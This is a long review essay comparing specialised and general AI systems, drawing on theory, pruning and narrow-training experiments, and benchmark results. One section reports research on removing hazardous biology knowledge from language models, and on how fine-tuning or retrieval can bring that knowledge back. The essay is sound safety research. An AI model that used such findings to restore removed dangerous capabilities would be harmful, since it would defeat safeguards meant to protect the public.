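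A related theorem about learning from examples averages over this kind of noise. For yes-or-no questions, it implies that every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right on average, because the cases it has seen carry no information about the rest. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the underlying assumption absurd for the real world, where people often generalise from experience and usually succeed.

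Goldblum and colleagues also argue that neural networks are already biased towards simple patterns, so nobody has to tailor them to each field. They took tables of data about advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged the numbers into grids, and gave them to networks built for recognising images. The tables had none of the spatial layout of a photograph, but the networks still learned from them well enough for the team to prove guarantees about their accuracy on new cases. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 was strongly biased towards number sequences with short rules, and the bias was stronger in larger versions. Even untrained language models with random weights had some of this bias.

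This is a good answer to the claim that each problem needs its own kind of learner, but it doesn't settle whether one trained network should do many jobs. The image networks learned each table separately, so a company could use the same learning method to build a hundred specialised systems. Goldfeder and colleagues could accept all the experiment's results and still want separate networks for proteins and laundry.

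### Limited resources and conflicting tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues' energy argument is separate from the No Free Lunch theorem, though they present it as a restatement of the theorem. Wolpert and Macready count the points an algorithm tries, not its running time. Their theorem therefore doesn't support the energy argument, which depends on how much the tasks have in common.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 100 units of computing power and ten tasks. If the tasks have nothing in common, a general system can use only 10 units on each, and a specialised system that uses all 100 on one task will do much better at it. But suppose 60 units go to something all ten tasks need, such as understanding English. Each task then benefits from 64 units, the 60 shared ones and 4 of its own. A specialised system with 100 units still does better at its one task, but ten specialised systems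 that split the 100 get only 10 each and do worse than the general system on every task.

A second recent argument for specialisation raises the same question. In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model only to calculate how beams bend under load. They propose that, for a fixed computing budget, a model's reliability multiplied by the range of subjects it covers can't exceed some limit. They call this a conjecture and say that a proof "remains an open problem". They also claim that the advantage of specialised models grows with the range of subjects, but this assumes that the subjects are largely independent. That assumption is the point in dispute, and there is some reason to doubt it, since engineers use the same algebra for beams and bridges.

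Training a network on one task can also make it worse at another, which is called negative transfer. Each task pushes the network's weights in the direction that reduces its own errors. If one task pushes a weight up and another pushes it down, the resulting compromise may suit neither. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) lists these conflicts among the causes, along with dissimilar tasks and unbalanced data, where a task with millions of examples outweighs one with a few hundred.

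The size of the network matters too. Adding languages to a multilingual model can make it worse at each of them because it runs out of capacity, a problem developers call "the curse of multilinguality". *ATLAS* (2025) studied this in 774 experiments on models of up to 2 billion weights, and includes a formula for how much larger the model and its training data must be to make room for more languages. At least for languages, then, developers seem able to overcome the problem with larger models and more data.

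Engineers can also reduce the conflict directly. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) describes some methods that balance how fast the tasks train and others that remove the part of one task's training update that works against another's. It criticises these methods for acting mainly after a conflict has appeared.

A network's training method may matter as much as the material it learns. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and programming. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning. They also compared teaching the subjects one after another with mixing them together.

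| Training | Average change from the starting model |
|---|---|
| Given answers, one subject at a time | −23.1% |
| Given answers, subjects mixed | +7.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one subject at a time | +24.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, subjects mixed | +12.6% |

The loss in the first row is a clear case of negative transfer, though most of it comes from the logic puzzles, where accuracy fell from 31% to 9%. Mixing the subjects turned the loss into a gain. Reinforcement learning caused no overall loss even without mixing, and practice in mathematics alone raised the model's science score from 34.9% to 42.5%. Zhu and colleagues trace the difference to the weights. Reinforcement learning changed them much less, and its changes for different subjects pointed in almost unrelated directions, so they rarely undid one another.

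The experiment used one small model and four subjects that all involve reasoning, so the result might not hold for less similar tasks, such as laundry. Still, the same four tasks hurt or helped each other depending on the training, which is evidence against the idea that breadth always brings negative transfer.

Goldfeder and colleagues write that a system folding both proteins and laundry won't match the protein specialist unless it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each request to a different part of the network, as many large models now do. But a customer would call such a system general, and so would most people worried about its safety. If specialised parts inside one model count as evidence for specialisation, it is hard to say what would count against it.

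They make a similar argument about planning. In the worst case, planning problems require an infeasible amount of computing, so an agent that deals with only a few kinds of situation can do better by using shortcuts. That is true, but a general planner can use the same shortcuts when it recognises the situation. Worst-case results mean that the general planner will fail on some problems, but so will the specialist if it ever meets them.

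### General or universal?

The paper grew out of a public argument between LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that there was "no such thing as general intelligence", because the phrase refers to human intelligence, which is specialised. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* gives both sides. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*.

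Hassabis claimed that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. His model is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. He thinks the human brain and today's large AI models both come close to being one. He wasn't claiming that brains are universal intelligences, which would act well in every computable environment. He also accepted that, under the No Free Lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns about.

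Goldfeder and colleagues answer that this misses the point, because even if brains are approximate Turing machines, which they doubt, people have finite memory, time and attention and can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Their argument is stronger than Hassabis's here. An old laptop also approximates a Turing machine, and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent, so being able to learn anything with unlimited resources can't be what makes people general. But they don't answer Hassabis's second argument, which is that human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people with those brains invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. Whatever evolution specialised our brains for turned out to be useful for a great many other things.

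Carlsen's losses to computers don't refute this. They show that humans are much less skilled at chess than a machine can be, but skill is different from breadth. LeCun himself attributes the gap to people lacking the memory to explore the tree of possible moves. People got around that limitation by building chess engines, which took programming, mathematics and electronics, none of which they evolved to do either.

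### The bitter lesson

The best-known historical argument for generality comes from *The Bitter Lesson* by Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods which use a lot of computing power eventually outperform others by a large margin. Researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, and someone overtakes them with a simpler method that can use more of it.

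His first example is chess. The machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from data replaced programs that looked for edges and other features their designers had chosen.

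Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is about general methods, though people often cite it against specialised AI. A general method can produce a specialised system. Deep Blue, the chess machine of 1997, used a general method but could only play chess, and each of AlphaZero's networks played only one game. Goldfeder and colleagues can therefore favour specialised systems and still say they agree with Sutton. They expect that as computing power grows, developers will need less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but they think the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

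The distinction is sound, though the history supports their case less than they suggest. Goldblum and colleagues point out that methods have also merged across fields. Vision and language used to need different programs, then different kinds of neural network, and now transformers can do both. Once the same method works in every field, developers can train one network on all the data and see whether the tasks help each other. They couldn't easily try that when every field had its own hand-built features.

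### What the disagreement comes down to

Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Goldfeder and colleagues say their SAI is closest to the researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. They object mainly to his calling it general and using humans as the benchmark. Hassabis also defines generality by what a system can learn. Ngo had in mind an AI that could quickly learn to outperform people at any task when he wrote about systems that generalise to new tasks with little training. Most people who use the term AGI would apply it to such an AI, and calling it specialised wouldn't make it any safer.

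LeCun and Hassabis agree that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. Each said so separately at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Hassabis described current systems as "nowhere near" it (Fortune, 2026). They disagree more about how intelligent those systems are. In a later report by The Decoder, LeCun suggests that language models aren't intelligent at all, because intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without prior training rather than accumulated knowledge.

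Goldfeder and colleagues want a variety of designs, with separate modules and "world models", which predict how a situation will change so that a system can plan. They make another mathematical argument against models that write one word at a time. If each word has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a hundred-word answer has only a 37% chance of containing no mistakes, and the chance is much lower for longer answers. But models can notice and correct mistakes, which is partly how AI agents complete long programming jobs. The argument wouldn't favour specialisation anyway, since a model that wrote only about proteins would accumulate errors in the same way.

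The prediction about proteins and laundry is plausible because the two tasks have so little in common, particularly if the specialist gets the same budget as the general system. The same prediction is much less plausible for law and medicine, or mathematics and programming. No theorem settles when a specialist will do better, because that depends on how much real tasks have in common and how well training can exploit what they share. Researchers have to find that out by training networks on broad and narrow data and comparing them.

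## Does a strong narrow system need broad training first?

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, compared narrow with broad training on a task simple enough to analyse completely. They want narrow systems to be practical, because a small model without irrelevant abilities might be cheaper and safer. But their networks learned one narrow skill only when they were also trained on other skills. They also found it hard to isolate a single skill from a network that has many.

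### The parity of 16 bits

The task uses parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. Each example contains 64 random bits (ones and zeros), but only a few of them matter. The right answer is 1 if the number of ones among those few is odd, and 0 if it is even. The network has to learn which positions matter from examples labelled with the right answer.

Four extra bits at the start, the control bits, determine which positions count. Each control bit has its own group of four positions. When only one control bit is on, the network has a simple subtask, the parity of four bits. When all four are on, it has a composite subtask, the parity of 16 bits. Here is an invented example of the composite subtask, without the 48 bits that don't matter:

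| Group | Bits | Number of ones | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 0 1 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0 0 0 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 1 0 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All 16 | | 7 | 1 |

A network that can already do the simple subtasks can combine their results instead of dealing with 16 bits at once. The four parities are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Three of them are ones, and three is odd, so the answer is 1.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on equal shares of the four simple subtasks and the composite one. Of these, 27 learned the composite subtask within 2 billion examples, usually within 200 million. When they trained 40 networks on the composite subtask alone, none learned it in 2 billion examples, even though this gave them five times as many examples of it as the mixed training did.

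Parity is hard to learn directly because a nearly correct solution does no better than guessing. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still gets half its answers wrong, since the bit it leaves out is as likely to be 1 as 0. Training works by small improvements, but here performance barely improves until the network has found every position. The number of possible solutions also grows quickly with the number of positions that matter. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 positions from 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

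The simple subtasks therefore act as a curriculum, much as arithmetic does for algebra. The networks learned them first, even though the training examples were mixed together. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one layer of the network computes the four group parities and the next layer combines them. Networks with only one layer between input and output did learn more slowly, and just 19 of 40 succeeded. Widening that layer to match the two-layer version's number of weights didn't help (16 of 40 succeeded). But the one-layer networks still did far better than networks trained on the composite subtask alone, so combining results from layer to layer can't be the whole explanation.

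### How much breadth?

The "broad" training in this experiment consisted of four closely related subtasks and their combination, so it gives no reason to think a programming model has to learn unrelated subjects such as Roman history. Developers who know which simpler skills a job depends on can teach only those. Leitão Filho and colleagues did roughly this with their small model for beam calculations. They generated 60,000 simulated problems at three levels of difficulty, named after bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees. At first, 70% of the training problems came from the easiest level, and the share of harder ones then grew. The model did well on new problems of the same kind. They didn't compare it with a general model fine-tuned on the same problems, so it is unclear whether broad training would have helped.

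For most professional work, nobody has a list of the simpler skills it depends on. A lawyer reading a contract uses knowledge of business, ordinary language, arithmetic and what people tend to quarrel about, and few lawyers could say where each piece came from. Training on almost everything supplies these prerequisites without anyone having to identify them. Michaud and colleagues think this may partly explain why large general models are so good at many narrow jobs. But they call their task "fairly contrived", don't know whether real tasks show such strong effects, and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text.

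An experiment with photographs found a milder and less consistent effect. In *Neural network task specialization via domain constraining*, Malashin and Ilyukhin (2025) trained a small network to recognise all 1,000 categories in the ImageNet collection. They then made specialists for three groups of categories, either by training a copy of the general network further on one group or by training a new network on that group alone. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with the general network, in percentage points.

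| Specialist | Categories | General network trained further | New network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 398 | +2.8 | +3.2 |
| Artefacts | 522 | +1.5 | +0.7 |
| Miscellaneous | 80 | +2.1 | −2.1 |

The animal specialist did slightly better without broad training, while the miscellaneous specialist needed it. The most likely reason is the amount of data. Eighty categories may have too few photographs to teach a network about shapes and backgrounds, and photographs of other things can provide the missing information. Malashin and Ilyukhin point out that pictures of aeroplanes can help a network recognise birds against the sky. They also found that the categories in each group had to be related for further training to help much. When they assigned categories at random, the average gain from that training fell from 2 points to 0.1.

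### Why proteins and weather could be learned narrowly

The best-known successes of narrow training are scientific. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 mainly on protein structures that laboratories determined over several decades and deposited in a public archive. Its weather model, GraphCast, learned from about 40 years of reconstructed global weather. Neither system needed to train first on a broad collection of text. Leitão Filho and colleagues cite both as precedents for radical specialisation.

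Protein structure prediction and weather forecasting both had a large, consistent record of exactly what the system had to predict. In both, the input contains most of what the answer depends on. AlphaFold 2 gets a protein's amino acid sequence and similar sequences from other organisms. GraphCast gets the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago. Neither task requires interpreting a written request or information about the person who made it. By contrast, much of what determines a contract's meaning isn't written in the contract.

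The scoring also helps, because it gives credit for partly correct answers. A forecast that is two degrees out is better than one that is ten degrees out, and a protein structure can be mostly right. Training can therefore improve these systems a little at a time, which is impossible with the parity of 16 bits. A network can find the intermediate steps on its own if each of them reduces the error.

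These systems are also fairly broad within their fields. AlphaFold 2 was trained on proteins from many kinds of organism, and GraphCast on weather data from the whole planet. Leaving out part of a field can make a model worse at that part. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a model trained without viral proteins was worse at predicting laboratory results for them than a model trained on everything (its rank correlation was 0.116 lower). Training it on the missing data closed the gap. Evidently the model hadn't at first learned everything about viral proteins from other proteins, even though the chemistry is the same.

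### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

If a system needs breadth to learn but not to work, developers could train a general model and then discard what the job doesn't require. The two main ways to do this are pruning, which removes parts of the trained network, and distillation, which trains a new, smaller network to imitate the large one's outputs. In distillation, the small network learns from the probabilities the large one assigns to all the possible answers, which are more informative than the correct answer alone. For a badly written 8, for example, the large network might assign a small probability to 6.

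Pruning would be easy if each skill had its own neurons (processing units). To test this, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks, then tried to preserve the networks' ability at one family while removing their ability at the other. They removed each neuron in turn, measured how much worse the network became at the tasks they wanted to keep, and deleted the neurons that mattered least. They then trained the pruned network a little more to recover lost performance.

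The two families of skills often depended on some of the same neurons. Even when a network was pruned as heavily as possible without losing the wanted tasks, a little training often brought back some of the unwanted ones. The severity of the problem varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. One suggested explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so each neuron has to serve several unrelated purposes.

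Further training can make the tasks less entangled. Michaud and colleagues trained the networks for longer on the wanted tasks, with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole neurons towards zero, so a neuron kept its weights only if it was useful enough to outweigh the penalty. They could then prune much more heavily, and the unwanted tasks no longer came back.

They went on to compare pruning, distillation and training from scratch on more natural problems. The first was to recognise handwritten even digits. Their general network could recognise all ten digits and had two layers of 1,200 neurons. They required every specialist to reach 97% accuracy. For a given size, the pruned networks generally needed less data to reach it than the distilled networks or the ones trained from scratch. Pruning could also produce smaller networks, whereas the other methods couldn't reliably reach 97% with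 fewer than 25 neurons.

The second problem was to predict Python code. They pruned a Meta language model with about a billion weights, then trained it further on Python. For comparison, they trained other models on Python from scratch and distilled others from a larger Meta model. Pruning again worked clearly better, as pruned models needed much less Python code to reach the same accuracy as other models of the same size.

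This comparison leaves out the training Meta had done on the general model. As Michaud and colleagues say, it therefore shows only that pruning is the efficient choice for someone who already has a general model. Most developers are now in that position, since companies publish such models for anyone to download. Michaud and colleagues also call the result tentative, because they used a simple pruning method and didn't tune the settings separately for each model size.

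More oddly, it hardly mattered which parts they removed. Deleting parts at random did more damage at first than deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python, but further training brought both models to almost the same accuracy. Apparently the model had no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least none their method could find. They tested the pruned models only on Python, which is a serious omission for anyone who wants narrow AI for safety, because a small model can still have unwanted abilities.

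Michaud and colleagues end by asking what general ability consists of. If a general model is a huge collection of separate mechanisms, each for a particular kind of task, it should be possible to extract the ones a job needs and get a specialist that is just as good. But if the model's ability comes from a single method of reasoning that it applies to everything, a specialist would either lack that method and be weaker, or keep it and remain general. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

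### Leaving knowledge out

Other researchers have tried to narrow models in a more limited way, by removing only one subject. They usually want to remove knowledge that could help someone do harm, such as dangerous biology. The simplest method is to filter the training data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed documents about potentially dangerous biology. The strictest version used a list of keywords to remove between 8% and 9% of all documents. The resulting models did no better than chance on one kind of test about the subject, and they showed no loss in unrelated abilities. However, O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much data could have effects that standard tests miss. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) gives some support to this warning, because it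 found that large models with enough training benefit even from text that developers normally discard as poor.

Filtering whole documents can discard a useful article because of one sentence about the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered individual tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for whole-document filtering. When asked about bone cysts, one filtered model described them as a type of bacteria. Filtering also slightly reduced performance in biology, which overlaps with medicine, but had no measurable effect on other sciences or the humanities.

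Because all this filtering happens before training, a developer who wants several versions of a model has to train each one separately. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried instead to store a model's knowledge of a subject in one removable part of its network. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and reserved a few of its components for biology. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, only the reserved components changed. On some of the other articles, they switched those components off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. Setting the reserved components to zero after training removed much of the model's knowledge of biology. The method slowed the model's learning of everything else by about 5% or 6%.

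This works even when the labels are incomplete. Once the reserved components have begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text about it mostly changes them too. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a similar advantage with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When they labelled only half the data, filtered models still did as well on the subjects they were supposed to lack as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. With removable modules, the figure was 60%.

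Roland and colleagues could switch the modules on in any combination, so one training run yielded 16 versions of the model. They tested models of up to 5 billion weights, and the modules matched data filtering closely at every size. They accept that some abilities overlap so much that "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method."

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to finished models, where the hazardous knowledge is already mixed with other knowledge. Their models consist partly of many small "experts", and a router sends each token to a few of them. They added new experts, trained only these on the hazardous subject, and trained the original experts to work without them. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts gradually faded, and deleting the new experts removed most of the rest. In one model, accuracy on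 a test of hazardous biology fell by 48.4 percentage points, while accuracy on a test of general knowledge changed by less than 3.

### How easily the knowledge returns

How quickly a narrowed model can relearn the removed knowledge depends heavily on how the developers removed it. The older approach, unlearning, trains a finished model to perform badly on the unwanted subject, and further training usually brings the knowledge back quickly. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues restored biology to an unlearned model in 50 steps of fine-tuning. The model with removable components needed 350 steps, as many as a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment.

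Larger experiments had similar results. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. Jin and colleagues tested the more ordinary case of fine-tuning a model for another purpose. This raised the best unlearned model's accuracy on hazardous biology from 44% to 78%, close to the original model's 83%. In the model with deleted experts, accuracy rose from 32% to 43%. *DETER* (2026) describes a way to slow relearning further by suppressing a subject during pretraining as well as filtering it out.

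Filtering a skill out of the training data does not remove it permanently. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), a model with 7 billion weights was trained on text that contained almost none of the programming language Rust. Only 17.6% of its Rust programs compiled (passed the basic check a program needs before it can run), compared with 44.7% for a model trained on unfiltered text. After both models trained on another 500 million tokens of unfiltered text, the filtered model scored 37.4% and the other 41.1%. To reach the same accuracy on Rust terms, the filtered model needed only 13% to 28% as much Rust as the other model, presumably because it already knew how to program in other languages.

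The same general ability lets a model use facts it didn't learn in training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions about the missing biology along with a passage that contained the answer, the models did well. A model with a search engine could find such passages itself. So these models are less narrow than the gaps in their knowledge suggest, because they can still read about the subject and reason about what they read.

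Removing that ability too would damage the specialist, at least if its work involves language. Roland and colleagues also tested an older design in which each subject has its own module, with no shared core. It performed poorly when some subjects had much less data than others, because every module had to learn the basics of language from its own small share of the text.

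## Do specialised or general systems perform better today?

Specialised systems have won some recent tests of finished systems, and general systems have won others. In competitive programming, where a computer can check the answers, each kind has led at different times. The best-known contest is the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly event for secondary-school students. Contestants have ten hours over two days to solve six problems worth 100 points each. They can submit up to 50 programs per problem, and a program that solves only an easier part of a problem (a subtask) still earns some points. About one contestant in twelve wins gold.

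### A specialised system and its general successor

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a specialised system that OpenAI entered in the 2024 olympiad. OpenAI built it by giving o1, a general reasoning model, further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. Engineers also designed a procedure for the contest, in which the model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, along with random inputs to test them on. The system ran the programs, grouped those that gave identical outputs and ranked the groups with a scoring formula. It then submitted the most promising programs, starting with the hardest subtasks.

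This earned 213 of 600 points, close to the middle of the field. Fifty random picks per problem would have earned 156 on average, so the selection procedure added nearly 60 points. But it often failed to pick a good program that o1-ioi had written. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, o1-ioi scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold.

OpenAI trained its next model, o3, with more reinforcement learning and gave it no procedure designed for the contest. On the same six problems, o3 scored 395.64 within the limit of 50 submissions. It made 1,024 attempts at each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. During training, o3 had also developed its own way of checking its work. It would write a slow program that was easy to get right, then check whether its fast program gave the same answers on small cases.

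On Codeforces, a programming contest website, the general o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra training on programming raised it to 1807, and the hand-made procedure raised it to 2214, so specialising o1 added 541 points in total. An early version of o3, a better general model, reached 2724 without the procedure, 510 points higher than the specialised o1.

This comparison is an imperfect test of the two designs, because o3 had far more training than o1, and the version of o3 that attempted the olympiad problems was also trained on more recent data. OpenAI did not report a specialised version of o3, which might have scored higher still. The comparison does show that a general model can overtake a specialised version of its predecessor, and o3 did so in less than half a year.

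Hand-made procedures remained useful for other models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, a general OpenAI model that anyone can download, on the 2025 olympiad problems. The model wrote 5,000 programs per subtask. Submitting a random selection scored 300 points, and submitting the programs with the longest reasoning, much like OpenAI's rule for o3, scored 277. Grouping the programs by their outputs and having the model judge a tournament between the groups raised the score to 446.75, enough for gold. OpenAI also reported a gold-level result in 2025, equivalent to sixth place, but didn't disclose how much of that system it had built for the contest.

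### NVIDIA's olympiad system

The highest score so far belongs to a specialised system. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) describe how a team at the chip company NVIDIA ran it on the 2026 problems during the olympiad, before the problems became public. It scored 535.4 of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant and a gold threshold of 361.12. Ficek and colleagues know of no earlier case of an AI system beating the best human on an olympiad problem set. The organisers didn't supervise the run, but NVIDIA kept to the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The system had more computing power than the contestants, using up to 760 of NVIDIA's advanced chips at once.

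The team used two general models to build the specialised system. They started from Nemotron-3-Ultra, an NVIDIA model with 550 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on worked solutions to programming problems, which they got from GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

During the contest, the system worked on each problem in five rounds. In each of the first four, it wrote 200 programs, submitted ten different ones, and received a score for each subtask. The next round began with some of the best programs so far and their scores, so the model could concentrate on what was still missing. In the last round, it wrote 1,000 programs and used extra tests to choose the final ten. The team added this larger round for the olympiad, but it may not have mattered much. Five later runs with the standard procedure averaged 521.72, which also beats the best human score.

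The fine-tuned models look less impressive when they get only one attempt at each problem. The table shows results on the 2025 olympiad. "Ultra-CC" and "Nano-CC" are the team's specialised versions of a large and a small Nemotron model.

| Model | Kind | Share of points, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | General | 66.0% |
| Ultra-CC, taught by GLM-5.2 | Specialised | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General | 56.8% |
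| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | General | 55.3% |
| Ultra-CC, taught by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Specialised | 50.7% |
| Nano-CC, taught by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Specialised | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | General | 45.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | General | 21.7% |

None of the specialised models matched its general teacher model. The team had compressed the version used in the live contest to make it run faster, which lowered its score on this test to 52.8%, below the figure in the table. That version won by making many attempts and learning from the scores. On the 2025 problems, the version of Ultra-CC trained with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its teacher improved from 343.9 points after one round to 502.0 after five. GLM-5.2 might well have done better with the same five rounds of feedback, but the main results don't include that test.

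Specialising also helped the small model much more than the large one. Nano-CC gained almost 27 percentage points and overtook the general Nemotron-3-Ultra, even though it uses only 3 billion weights at a time, compared with the larger model's 55 billion. Ultra-CC gained about 5 points from the same teacher. Part of the difference may come from the training, because the small model was trained on more examples, went through them three times and then had reinforcement learning. But Ultra-CC still scored higher after much less training, so a developer who can afford to run the large model would do better to specialise that one.

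### Science and teaching

In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that are closer to laboratory work than Olympiad problems are. They collected 1,116 questions from experts in chemistry, biology and materials science. Most require the model to draw a conclusion from experimental evidence, such as a spectrum, a microscope image or a table of measurements, without going beyond what the evidence supports.

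The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four models specialised in science averaged 25.0%. The best general model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best specialised one scored 29.0%.

The gap is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation. All four science models come from Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern family, because few science models can handle both images and text. Han and colleagues compared them with the newest models from Google and OpenAI, and say they can't separate specialisation from differences in size, training and settings. Comparing each science model with the general model it started from would be more informative.

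The general models weren't good at this work either. The most common mistake for both general and specialised models was reading an image imprecisely, for example getting the wrong value from a curve. A small program that only reads such curves might help more than another large model.

*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap in education. It compared seven general models with two specialised ones: InnoSpark-235B, which had further training for teaching, and a version of it with extra safety training. One set of tasks covered ordinary teaching, such as planning lessons and tutoring a simulated student. Another tested judgement, such as choosing the response that would best help a struggling pupil.

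| Model | Kind | Teaching tasks | Educational judgement | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | General | 94.6 | 75.3 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 94.4 | 75.1 | 76.6 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | General | 92.7 | 69.5 | 78.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | General | 89.7 | 73.5 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General | 88.5 | 69.5 | 86.1 |
| InnoSpark-235B | Specialised | 87.5 | 65.9 | 78.0 |
| Safe-InnoSpark | Specialised | 87.3 | 65.2 | 87.6 |
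| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | General | 84.9 | 71.5 | 89.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | General | 79.2 | 75.0 | 89.5 |

The specialised models came sixth and seventh of nine in teaching and last in judgement. However, the comparison used only 45 teaching tasks, another AI model graded the answers, and the general models were newer. Jiang and colleagues say that the education models had been among the strongest available, and that general models caught up within months through ordinary updates.

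Specialised training did work where it had a definite target. The safety version of InnoSpark refused 99.7% of the requests that it was supposed to refuse, more than any other model, and its overall safety score was almost ten points higher than the original's. (Some of these requests concern content that is sensitive specifically in Chinese schools, so a high refusal rate isn't desirable everywhere.)

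### The same data in a broader model

A comparison in biology comes closer to isolating the effect of breadth, because both models learned from the same facts. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a trillion-weight model trained on both general and scientific material. The training material included a specialised biology model's dataset, which the team rewrote in more fluent language. They then compared the two models on 21 tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins, such as predicting a protein's stability.

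The broader model averaged 52.45 and the biology model 39.24. The biology model was better on four of the tasks, in one case by a wide margin (63.09 to 34.50 at sorting RNA molecules into families). Nearly half of the broader model's advantage came from two tasks. In one of them, predicting how brightly proteins glow, the broader model scored 78.14 and the biology model 2.57. With a score that low, the biology model may not have learned the task at all, perhaps for a reason that has little to do with being specialised.

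The main problem with the comparison is model size. The team credit the result to both the model's larger size and its stronger general reasoning, but they changed these together, along with the wording of the data. A biology model with a trillion weights might have performed as well.

But general ability alone was not enough. On the same set of tasks, the specialised biology model easily beat two strong general models, GPT-5.2 (which scored 10.2) and Gemini-3-Pro (12.0). Results were similar for recordings of scientific signals, such as brain activity and animal calls. Intern-S1-Pro, which the team had given a component designed for such signals, scored higher than several older or smaller general models on all nine tasks reported.

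Intern-S1-Pro is the "general" model in this comparison, but Han and colleagues count it as one of their four specialised models. Both labels are reasonable, because it is broader than a biology model and has more scientific training than Gemini. It does very well on tasks like those it was trained on and poorly on unfamiliar questions about laboratory evidence, so a researcher could use it to support either side of the debate over specialised and general systems by choosing the test.

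### Retinal images

Medical imaging offers a more controlled test, because one team trained all the networks in the same way. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that first learned from everyday photographs (the ImageNet collection) with RETFound networks, which first learned from retinal images. The team then trained each network further on four diagnostic tasks. RETFound has 303 million weights, about eleven times as many as the best of the other networks.

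| Task | Best network that started with everyday photographs | Best network that started with retinal images |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting cross-sectional scans into eight categories | 97.96% | 97.29% |
| Diabetic macular oedema (swelling of the central retina) | 99.24% | 99.06% |
| Glaucoma | 93.19% | 92.57% |
| Severity of diabetic retinopathy (damage from diabetes) | 69.61% | 71.15% |

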